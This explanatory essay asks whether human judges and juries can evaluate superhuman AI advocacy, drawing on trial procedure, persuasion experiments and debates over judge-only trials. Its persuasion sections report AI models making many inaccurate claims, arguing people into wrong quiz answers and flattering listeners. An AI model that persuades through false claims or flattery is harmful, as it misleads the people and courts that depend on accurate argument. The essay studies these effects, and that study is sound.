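# Can Human Judges and Juries Evaluate Superhuman AI Advocacy?

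## What a trial asks of judge and jury, and what superhuman advocacy would change

In an adversarial trial, opposing parties gather the evidence and argue over it, and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. The United States inherited this method from English common law, along with the belief that a judge or jury who has heard both sides can tell which has the better case, even when the other has the better advocate. Human lawyers have always differed in skill, and courts have accepted this. AI systems that argue better than any human lawyer would make the difference much larger, and nobody yet knows whether judges and juries could still recognize the better case.

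The *tribunal* is whoever decides the case, whether a single judge, a panel of judges or a jury. The *fact-finder* is whoever within the tribunal decides what happened, which is the jury if there is one and otherwise the judge.

### How an adversarial trial works

Procedure varies between countries and between American states. In the federal courts of the United States a case runs roughly as follows.

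American litigants and their lawyers collect the evidence for a trial, whereas in some legal systems a judge or magistrate investigates. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, in *The Federal Court System in the United States*, describes the judge's role as regulating a contest that others conduct. In a civil case, where one party sues another, each side must identify its witnesses to the other, hand over documents and answer written questions under oath. Lawyers also question witnesses before trial in recorded sessions called depositions. In a criminal case, the executive branch investigates and prosecutes, and the two sides exchange less information. In both kinds of case, the judge and any jury mostly see what one side or the other chose to present.

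Most disputes never reach trial. More than 90 percent of federal criminal defendants plead guilty, and most civil cases end in settlement or dismissal. But lawyers consider the likely outcome of a trial when they negotiate, so a change in who wins trials would also change the terms of plea deals and settlements.

At trial, the work divides between law and fact. As the U.S. Courts explain in *Welcome to the Federal Courts*, the judge rules on which legal standards apply and which evidence is improper, while the jury settles the facts that the parties dispute. A federal criminal jury usually has twelve members and a civil jury between six and twelve. If the parties leave the facts to the judge as well, lawyers call it a bench trial. (The Constitution gives a right to a jury in many civil cases, though lawyers dispute whether that right covers the most complex ones.)

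Witnesses answer the lawyers' questions under oath, and the opposing lawyer may object. The U.S. Courts' *Understanding Federal Courts* lists the usual grounds, which are that the question is irrelevant, is unfairly prejudicial, or invites the witness to go beyond personal knowledge. Expert witnesses may go beyond personal knowledge and give opinions because they have special knowledge of a subject such as DNA, metal fatigue, or accounting. Each side commonly hires its own experts. The trial judge must exclude expert evidence that is too unreliable for the fact-finder to hear, a duty known as gatekeeping.

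After a witness has testified for one side, the other side's lawyer cross-examines the witness to test the testimony and, if possible, discredit it. In a small robbery case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Herring v. New York* (1975), Allen Braxton testified that Herring had asked him for money outside his home on Staten Island and swung a knife when he got none. Herring's lawyer compared this testimony with Braxton's earlier sworn statements. Braxton said at trial that Herring's voice was "soft", but he had told the grand jury it was "kind of loud". He also testified that Herring swung the knife once, though the complaint he filed the day after the incident said "a couple of times".

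Once all the evidence is in, each side normally gives a closing argument, the one point at which a lawyer can present the case as a whole and show where the other side's version fails. Herring's judge, sitting without a jury, declined to hear one from his lawyer and convicted him, even though the only two prosecution witnesses disagreed by about 45 minutes on when they had found Herring and the trial had been interrupted by a weekend. The Supreme Court held that this denied Herring the assistance of counsel. The majority said the system rests on the premise that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" best serves to convict the guilty and free the innocent. They granted that some cases look open and shut, but said that a judge cannot know which of those cases a closing argument would change until the judge has heard it, and that legal training does not make memory or reasoning infallible.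 Judges still have wide power to cut off repetitive or rambling argument.

In a jury trial, the judge then explains the law, and the jurors must decide whether the evidence is strong enough for that kind of case. A civil plaintiff needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt". The difference between these standards decided *In re Winship*, a 1970 U.S. Supreme Court case. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, but acknowledged that the proof met the lower standard and might not meet the higher one. The finding allowed the state to confine the boy for up to six years. The Supreme Court reversed because a charge of that kind required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

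Justice Harlan, concurring, wrote that a fact-finder cannot know for certain what happened in the past and can only form a belief about what probably happened. The standard of proof sets how strong that belief should be. Setting it also means choosing between errors. With a lower standard in criminal trials, courts would free somewhat fewer guilty people but run a far greater risk of convicting innocent ones. In a civil suit for money, wrongly finding for the plaintiff is generally no worse than wrongly finding for the defendant, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough.

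The standard of proof is therefore a rule about what jurors believe, which advocates try to influence. A prosecutor who could make jurors feel sure without better evidence would meet the standard without proving the case. A defence advocate would have an even easier job, needing only to leave jurors unsure.

A federal criminal verdict must be unanimous. If the jurors cannot agree, the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecution may try again before another jury. If the jurors acquit, the government cannot appeal. A convicted defendant or the loser of a civil trial can appeal, usually to a panel of three judges who read the trial record and the parties' written arguments, called briefs. These judges look for mistakes of law or procedure. They hear no new evidence and normally accept the trial court's findings of fact, so if an advocate has persuaded a jury of something false, an appeal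 will often fail to correct it.

### What would make advocacy superhuman

The term *superhuman advocacy* covers both persuading better than the best human advocates could with the same case and producing arguments that the tribunal cannot check without help. A single AI system might have both abilities, but they cause different kinds of failure.

If an advocate can persuade people regardless of the merits, verdicts drift towards whoever has that advocate, possibly without anyone in the courtroom noticing, since the jurors will feel that they followed the evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that campaigns and lobbying firms with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have stronger cases or more talented human advocates. Their warning is about politics and fundraising, where there is no judge to exclude evidence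 and no formal cross-examination, so it applies only partly to courts.

An argument that a tribunal cannot check is a different problem, because the argument may be right. In a pollution suit, for example, one side's AI system might work out from millions of sensor readings which factory released a chemical, using a chain of inference that no juror could follow in a month. The jurors could take the conclusion on trust, but then the AI system would have more or less decided the point for them. If they disregarded it, a true claim might lose because it was hard to follow. Making the advocate less eloquent would not prevent either outcome.

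It also matters whether one side has such an advocate or both do. Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones, in *Force Multiplier?*, argue that the justice system assumes that lawyers and judges can understand and use information, and that this ability is spread widely enough for each side to test the other. They think AI can widen existing gaps in that ability, or narrow them if lawyers get proper training and supervision. The law professor Oisin Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, argues that when a decision-maker leans towards the stronger advocate, the advantage goes to whoever has the resources to engage one.

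If both sides have equally strong AI advocates, that advantage disappears, but the better case may still win less often than it did with human lawyers. Two brilliant advocates might bring out every point that matters, or they might make both cases look equally good. When the tribunal can check neither argument, hearing two is not much better than hearing one, unless an advocate can point to a flaw in the other's argument that ordinary people can see. Much of the hope for adversarial trials with AI advocates rests on their ability to do this. The trials might not get cheaper, either. In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the adversarial structure can keep advanced AI from lowering what it costs clients to get the outcome they want. One plausible reason is that each side has to answer whatever the other files.

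### Three meanings of "evaluate"

Saying that a tribunal can evaluate an argument may mean that it reaches the right result. This is the plainest meaning and often the hardest to test, because outside a laboratory nobody has an answer key, and a hard point of law may have no agreed answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) study AI systems in the role of judge. They deliberately chose such hard points, so they had to measure how much decisions change with the quality of the advocate instead of whether the decisions are right.

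That suggests another meaning, which is that the tribunal responds more to the merits than to the advocate. The *effect of the merits* is how much a party's chance of winning changes when only the strength of its case changes. The *effect of the advocate* is how much that chance changes when only the advocate changes. An experimenter can estimate the effect of the advocate without knowing who should have won, which is a major practical advantage.

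"Evaluate" may also mean that the tribunal understands the reasons for its decision and could defend them. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal theorist Lon Fuller (1978) treated this as essential to what courts do. A livestock judge at an agricultural fair must be impartial but need not listen to the farmers, whereas a court must let the parties present proofs and reasoned arguments. A decision based on reasoned argument must also meet the test of reason. Fuller wrote that the proceeding becomes a farce if the decision makes no pretence of doing so.

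A jury that accepts an AI advocate's analysis because such analyses usually turn out to be right might reach the right verdict very often without understanding any of the reasoning. A jury can also follow every step of an argument and still get the facts wrong because a witness lied.

### How open to persuasion should a tribunal be?

In an invented example, two companies dispute a contract, and one has the better case. If the trial were run 100 times with equally able advocates, the better case would win 80 times. If the weaker case had the stronger advocate and nothing else changed, the better case would win 55 times, so the effect of the advocate is 25 percentage points. With equal advocates, a company would win 80 times in 100 with the better case and 20 times with the weaker one, so the effect of the merits is 60 points. The merits affect the outcome more than the advocate does, but the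 deserving side still loses 25 more trials in 100 when its opponent has the stronger advocate.

It is tempting to conclude that the effect of the advocate ought to be zero. A judge who decides from the file and ignores the lawyers would achieve that, and would also miss everything the lawyers could have pointed out, such as the 45 minutes in Herring's trial. Suttle and Lillis put the difficulty in the words of the philosopher Amalia Amaya, who asks of judges a willingness to change position that avoids "floppiness and fleetingness" as well as "rigidity and stubbornness". Adding a rigid tribunal and a floppy one to the example, again with invented numbers, gives this:

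| Tribunal | Better case wins, equal advocates | Better case wins, stronger advocate for the weaker case | Effect of the advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to argument | 80 in 100 | 55 in 100 | 25 points |
| Rigid | 60 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 0 points |
| Floppy | 80 in 100 | 10 in 100 | 70 points |

The rigid tribunal does much worse than the open one when the advocates are equal and slightly better when the weaker case has the stronger advocate. Which is better overall depends on how often the advocates are mismatched in this way. Call that share of trials *q*, and suppose the advocates are equal in the rest. The better case then wins 80 − 25*q* trials in 100 before the open tribunal and 60 before the rigid one. The two are equal at *q* = 0.8, so a tribunal does better by listening to the advocates unless the weaker case has the stronger advocate in more than four trials out of five.

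Now suppose the stronger advocate is superhuman, and the better case wins only 30 times in 100 against it. The advocate's effect rises to 50 points, the open tribunal's score becomes 80 − 50*q*, and the break-even value of *q* drops to 0.4. Under these assumptions, if the weaker side has the superhuman advocate in half of all trials, the better case would win more often before a judge who refused to listen to the advocates. The tribunal is no more gullible than before, but the openness that improved its decisions with human lawyers now makes them worse.

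Nobody knows the real figures for human judges. Suttle notes that comparing them with AI judges would require experiments on human judges, and no published experiment appears to have tested real judges or sworn juries with superhuman advocates on opposing sides. Evidence from simulated trials, online persuasion and legal history can substitute for such an experiment only to the extent that those settings resemble a courtroom.

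### The tasks of a tribunal

Courts do not face a single choice between listening and refusing to listen. They face a string of narrower tasks, and people may manage some of them against a superhuman advocate and fail at others. How hard the tasks become depends on how persuasive AI advocates already are. The tasks themselves, roughly in the order in which a case raises them, are:

1. deciding whether a judge or a jury hears the case;
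2. choosing the jurors;
3. deciding whether counsel may address the jury at all, a question that occupied England from the 1720s to 1836;
4. setting limits on AI in the courtroom;
5. deciding which expert evidence the fact-finder may hear;
6. following scientific and statistical evidence;
7. deciding which expert to believe;
8. weighing two opposed cases against each other;
9. checking the factual claims that people make to appeal courts;
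10. giving a verdict that the losing side has reason to accept.

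## How persuasive AI advocates already are

The most capable AI systems are already superhuman advocates in typed conversation, where they persuade people better than laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters do. This lead may not carry over to a courtroom, because part of it comes from AI systems writing faster than people can type.

### Four experiments against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on a UK policy issue. A web platform then paired each participant at random with a human or an AI persuader. Participants exchanged typed messages with their partner for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether their partner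 was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in ratings beyond the control group's shift.

The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information. To find strong human opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best 87 back. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

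The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. None of the human groups came close:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

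Group averages could hide an exceptional individual, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems in those experiments. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

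A shift in opinion does not always change who wins. Suppose a civil juror would think the plaintiff's claim 48 percent likely to be true after hearing an elite debater, but 4.6 points more likely, or 52.6 percent, after hearing an AI system. The AI system would change that juror's verdict, because the claim would now seem more likely than not. A juror who would be at 30 percent after hearing the debater would reach only 34.6 percent with the AI system and still find for the defendant. The same 4.6-point advantage could therefore change the outcome of many close cases but hardly any lopsided ones.

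The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI system about 21 pence more. The sums are small, but they make it harder to argue that participants were only moving a slider to please the researchers.

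### Why the AI systems won

Debaters coached with an AI that had beaten them showed little sign of becoming more persuasive, although board game players have learned from opponents that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but they became only about one point more persuasive, which could easily be chance.

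Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. Before coaching, the debaters averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per reply, while the AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held the AI systems to about 55 words and 92 seconds, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The researchers' explanation is *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims, such as "burglaries fell by a tenth last year", that a persuader makes in one conversation. The AI systems made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, average claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. They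 thought the slowed AI systems argued less strongly and taught them less, but their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

Claim density is probably not the whole explanation, though. The speed limit changed the length, pace and content of the messages at the same time. Correlations across 13 group averages also tend to be stronger than correlations across individual conversations. And the debaters' 54 percent increase was only 1.6 claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation even after coaching. The slowed AI systems made more than twice as many but were only as persuasive as the debaters.

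It is also unclear why extra claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. The last possibility should worry courts most, because an advocate can lengthen a list without improving the case.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on participants had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading gives courts little protection, because jurors begin deliberating soon after closing arguments and usually reach a verdict within hours or days. They cannot take it back if they change their minds months later. In a long trial, the effect of an opening statement might fade before deliberations begin, but the effect of a closing argument would have little time to do so.

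### Persuading people of things that are false

An advocate who gives a jury more information may help it if the information is accurate, but listeners in these experiments were bad at judging accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were both associated with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

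An earlier and larger project had looked at what happens to accuracy when an AI system becomes more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 AI models talk to nearly 77,000 UK adults about 707 political issues. They tried eight sets of instructions, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence, which made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. (Tailoring arguments to the listener's personal data added less than half a point.)

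The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when told to use information, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across all settings.

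The models' false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If so, a court that kept AI advocates truthful might not make them much less persuasive. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness is not fixed, either. In the later experiments against human experts, some AI models were more accurate on average than the humans and others were far less accurate.

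This kind of persuasion also doesn't require the largest models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the listener most, and the system sent that one. With this addition, a small model that anyone can download persuaded at least as well as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Litigants without much money might therefore have good AI advocates too, although the richer side could still buy better ones.

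Opinions about policy have no answer key, so these experiments cannot show whether people ended up nearer the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, most of which have a known correct answer. Each quiz taker was paired with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and on each question the persuader argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Another group took the quiz without a persuader and got 70.2 percent right.

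| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it argued for right answers and harmed them more when it argued for wrong ones. Since the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random, averaging the two columns gives overall accuracy, which was about 70 percent with a human persuader and 69 percent with Claude. On balance, quiz takers gained nothing from listening to a lone persuader who was as likely to be wrong as right. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was no better than the humans at arguing for right answers but was better at arguing for wrong ones.

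More encouragingly, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points by roughly a point with every question, mainly because people stopped following it towards wrong answers. After staying confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, quiz takers followed Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Catching a human persuader arguing for a wrong answer had no such effect. Jurors would have fewer chances to learn this caution, because most of what they know about a case comes from the witnesses and advocates, whereas a quiz taker may already know which river is longest.

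Sounding certain does not seem to explain why newer AI systems persuade people better than humans do. In the experiments against debaters and canvassers, the AI systems used fewer words such as "completely" and "totally" than the humans did, and adjusting for these words left the AI systems' lead intact. Liu and colleagues had suspected that Claude won by sounding certain, because it used more of these words and they were associated with success.

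### When the readers are lawyers

Online volunteers may be easier to impress than people with legal training. In the closest test, law professors did prefer the AI's work, but the work was not advocacy. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors wrote short answers to questions a first-year student might bring to office hours. Two of Google's AI products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give to a student. They preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75 percent of the time. They also marked 12 percent of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5 percent of the AI answers.

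All 16 professors leaned towards the AI answers, and those whose own answers were best were no less likely than the rest to choose them. Longer answers won more often, but length, organisation and tone explained only part of the preference. On hypotheticals, where students must apply the law to new facts, the AI answers won nearly as often as on recall questions.

A tutoring answer explains the law to someone who wants to learn it, while a lawyer writes a brief to win for one client, on the facts in one trial record, against an opponent who will attack every weak point. The professors aimed to spend three minutes or less on an answer and did no research for it, so the test is weak evidence of what a lawyer can do in three weeks. They also judged which answer would help a student, not which party should win. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part.

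Tests closer to legal practice have mostly used older systems. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. *Lawyer Beats AI In Mock Trial Experiment* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that a human lawyer beat an advocate who relied mainly on AI at a mock trial in Sydney that year. It was a single case about a driver's alleged phone use, heard by one law professor.

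Some appellate lawyers think they are still more persuasive than AI. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, Moskovitz (2026) grants that AI can write well-researched and logically organised appeal briefs, but argues that experienced appellate lawyers remain better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating the human factors that sway judges. Moskovitz runs a group of former appellate judges and court research attorneys and so knows the audience well, but also has a financial interest in this view, having launched a coaching service for brief writers a few weeks earlier. Daily Journal's *Veteran appellate lawyer launches AI-free brief coaching service* (2026) describes the service as favouring human judgment over AI. The debaters' defeat gives some reason to doubt the claim about human factors. Most human persuaders in those experiments said they had relied more on stories, values or careful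 listening than on facts, and they did no better for it. Judges may respond differently from online volunteers, but that still needs to be tested.

The test would not be hard to design. Judges or law clerks would read briefs in the same appeal, some by experienced appellate lawyers and some by a current AI system, without knowing which were which, and say how they would decide. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest in subject, *BriefMe* (2025), tests AI models on parts of brief writing, such as summarising and completing arguments, but another AI model grades the results, and legal experts checked that grader only on a small scale.

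The available evidence from inside a court is testimony. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal writing in a personal capacity, describes a brief that reads as though a careful lawyer wrote it, and has no way of knowing whether one did. Mixon (2026) argues in *The brief on my desk is good* that good prose used to be evidence of careful thought because it took so much work to produce. Now Mixon looks up the citations and checks whether the case supports each confident sentence, and sometimes it does not. Checking gives court staff a protection that the online volunteers lacked, but it takes time, and an AI system can produce confident sentences much faster than anyone can check them.

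### Spoken argument

Much of a trial happens aloud, but there is little evidence on spoken AI persuasion. In 2025 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued before the U.S. Supreme Court. Claude then answered the justices' actual questions in a synthetic copy of Unikowsky's voice. Unikowsky concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, found many of the answers plausible, but they note that the audio needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. The justices had asked Unikowsky the questions, not Claude, so they could not follow up on any weak answers from Claude, and they did not rate its performance.

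*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment, though with an old model and no human speakers for comparison. The 616 participants either talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, or, in a control group, recorded their own views. In some conversations the researchers told the model which side to take, but they never told it to persuade. People's opinions moved towards whichever side it took, and moved further when it took the feminist side. They also moved towards the feminist side when the model had no assigned side. GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone. This affected how people experienced the conversation but had no detectable link to whether they changed their minds.

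AI can change minds by voice, but on present evidence it is doubtful that it would beat a good trial lawyer that way. Its lead in text came from writing faster than the human debaters, who typed about 34 words a minute. When the AI systems' speed was limited, they only tied. Oral argument imposes a similar limit, because an AI advocate has to speak at roughly the same pace as a lawyer for the jury to follow. The lawyer also speaks several times faster than the debaters typed and has had weeks to prepare. AI systems would still have an advantage in immediately finding the right fact when a witness says something unexpected. In written filings, they could also overwhelm the other side with material, unless the court limits length.

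### From paid volunteers to sworn jurors

The people in these experiments were mostly online volunteers who had chosen to discuss politics or take a quiz for modest pay, whereas jurors are summoned by a court. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI advantage in nearly all the demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined. The advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and jurors usually know very little about a case when it starts.

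Jurors also do not normally talk with the advocates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message by the same model, so a speech to a silent jury may lose some of the effect. Appeal judges interrupt advocates with questions, so their hearings are closer to a conversation. One-way messages can still be persuasive. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, the older GPT-4 wrote political messages that rivalled those of human persuasion experts.

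The largest difference from a trial is that participants heard only one side. At trial, an opposing lawyer would have objected to the false claims or answered them in closing. An opponent working at human speed could hardly answer 37 claims in the time it took to make them, but might not need to if exposing two or three as false made the jury distrust the rest. Unlike one-sided experiments, experiments with opposing AI advocates can test whether this happens.

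Jurors swear to decide on the evidence, and someone's liberty or livelihood depends on their verdict, which may make them more careful than a study participant marking an answer on a slider. But care may not be enough, since Claude misled the quiz takers even though they stood to earn money for correct answers.

Finally, jurors deliberate, so one who spotted an error can tell the others. But if the same speech has persuaded most of them, discussion may only strengthen their view. Where the verdict must be unanimous, an AI prosecutor would have to persuade every juror, while an AI defence advocate could block a conviction by persuading one.

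## Deciding whether a judge or a jury hears the case

If a superhuman advocate could mislead a jury, one response is to let a judge decide the case instead. American courts and British governments have considered this for decades, in disputes over accounts, patents and financial fraud that they feared jurors could not follow. Using a judge helps the better case win only if judges are harder to mislead than jurors, and there is little evidence that they are.

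### The right to a civil jury

The Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, ratified in 1791, preserves "the right of trial by jury" in "suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars. It binds only the federal courts, but nearly every state guarantees civil juries in its own constitution.

Judges have taken the word "preserved" literally. In *United States v. Wonson* (1812), Justice Joseph Story held that the amendment referred to the common law of England, and the Supreme Court later settled on English law as it stood in 1791. Therefore, to decide whether a party can have a jury, a federal judge asks which English court would have heard such a dispute in that year. Common-law courts awarded damages and used juries. The Court of Chancery, whose rules lawyers call equity, gave other remedies, such as orders to stop doing something, and normally decided cases without a jury.

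Many modern claims did not exist in 1791, so judges look for the closest equivalent from that time, but they give even more weight to the remedy. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the Securities and Exchange Commission have a right to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties, because only common-law courts imposed payments meant to punish. The right to a jury does not depend on how difficult the case is. A dispute over a broken fence and an antitrust suit with millions of documents both go to a jury if the plaintiff wants damages.

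### Can a civil case be too complex for a jury?

The argument that some cases are too hard for jurors draws heavily on a footnote in *Ross v. Bernhard* (1970), in which the Supreme Court allowed a jury trial to shareholders suing on their company's behalf. Footnote 10 listed three factors that determine whether an issue is one for a jury: how courts treated it before federal courts merged law and equity in 1938, the remedy sought, and "the practical abilities and limitations of juries". The Court did not explain the third factor or rely on it. During the 1970s, defendants in large commercial suits used that factor to argue for a *complexity exception*, under which the right to a jury would not apply to civil cases too complex for one.

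The federal appeals court for the western states rejected the exception in *In re U.S. Financial Securities Litigation* (9th Cir. 1979). Investors in a property company had sued after it collapsed. The trial judge expected a two-year trial with about 100,000 pages of documents, and refused to have a jury. The appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. The majority thought a footnote was too slight a basis for changing a constitutional right, and doubted that a single judge finds facts better than a group of citizens. They also thought that anyone who assumed jurors could not follow the case was underestimating the lawyers, whose job was to make it understandable.

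A year later, the appeals court in Philadelphia came out the other way in *In re Japanese Electronic Products Antitrust Litigation* (3d Cir. 1980). American television makers had accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for some 30 years to drive them out of business. After nine years of preparation, the parties had produced millions of documents and expected the trial to last a year. The court found no complexity exception in English history or in footnote 10. It relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without due process of law, and reasoned in four steps:

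1. Due process requires a fact-finder who decides rationally, with a reasonable understanding of the evidence and the law.
2. A few suits are so complex that no jury could reach that understanding.
3. In those suits the right to due process conflicts with the right to a jury, and an irrational verdict does a party more harm than the loss of a jury.
4. A judge should therefore decide them.

To recognise such a suit, a trial judge should consider its overall size, how hard its ideas are, and whether it can be divided into manageable parts. The fourth step also requires that a judge would understand a case that a jury could not. The court thought it reasonable to presume this, since judges are used to long trials and can study the record or reopen the evidence. This case never tested the presumption, because the suit ended without a trial after the Supreme Court ruled for the Japanese companies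 in 1986.

Scholars also disagreed about whether the historical test itself contained an exception for complex cases. In a 1980 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, Patrick Devlin, a retired judge of Britain's highest court, argued that an English Chancellor of 1791 could take over a suit that was too complicated for a jury to decide justly. The legal historian Morris Arnold argued the opposite that year in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. He wrote that Chancery heard complicated disputes because it had long dealt with matters such as accounts and trusts, and that there was no good example of it taking an ordinary damages suit for complexity alone. The best-known case supporting Devlin is *O'Connor v. Spaight* (1804), in which the Irish Lord Chancellor kept a dispute because the account between the parties had become too complicated for a jury trial. The case settles little because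 it was decided 13 years after 1791 and concerned an account.

Even if Devlin was right, the exception would probably be small today. In *Dairy Queen v. Wood* (1962), the Supreme Court accepted that some accounts might be too complicated for a jury, but pointed out that a judge can now appoint an assistant, called a master, to help the jurors understand them. With that help, few cases would still be too complicated for a jury.

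The Supreme Court came closest to comparing the abilities of judges and jurors in *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), which concerned a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's shop. The parties disagreed about whether "inventory" in the patent had to include the clothes. A jury sided with the patent's owner, but the trial judge overrode the verdict. The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that judges should decide the meaning of a patent's claims, the sentences that define what the patent covers. History and precedent gave no clear answer, so the justices considered who would do the job better. They said that interpreting documents is something judges are "likely to do better than jurors unburdened by training in exegesis". They also wanted a patent to mean the same thing in every court. Once the judge has interpreted the patent, a jury still decides whether a product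 infringes it.

*Markman* moved one kind of question to judges, but the Supreme Court has never adopted a general exception for hard cases. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Court said it had considered the practical limits of juries when it allowed administrative agencies to decide disputes without them, a much narrower use than defendants had hoped for. The Philadelphia court's decision still stands, but other federal appeals courts have not followed it, and none appears to have used its reasoning to uphold the denial of a jury. Federal judges instead simplify very complex cases by excluding evidence, splitting the trial into stages, or deciding before trial that one side has too little evidence to go to a jury.

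### Judge-only fraud trials in England

English courts seldom use juries in civil cases, so the same argument there is about criminal trials, especially for fraud. In 1986 a government committee under Lord Roskill, a senior judge, recommended that a judge and two lay members with financial expertise try complex frauds. One committee member, Walter Merricks, dissented, and Parliament did not adopt the proposal.

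Section 43 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 would have let prosecutors ask for trial by a judge alone in serious fraud cases. The judge would have had to find that the trial's length or complexity would make it very burdensome for jurors, and a trial could meet that test even if the jurors understood all of it. The section needed a further vote in both Houses of Parliament before it could take effect. Governments never won that vote, and Parliament repealed the section in 2012.

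Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, revived the proposal in his review of the criminal courts for the government. He recommended judge-only trials for certain complex cases such as fraud, according to a summary by JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes restrictions on jury trial. He also recommended that a judge and two magistrates hear cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less. The Courts and Tribunals Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026, went further and gave those shorter-sentence cases to a judge alone. Its clause 4 dealt separately with complex or lengthy cases involving fraud and other financial crime.

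The version of clause 4 that MPs debated in April let a court order a judge-only trial if at least one charge was on a list that included conspiracy to defraud, insider dealing, money laundering and bribery. The court had to consider how technical and long the case would be, and could not make the order if the charges included certain homicide or sexual offences. Opponents objected that someone accused of both insider dealing and a serious assault could be tried without a jury on both charges, but their amendment failed by nine votes to six.

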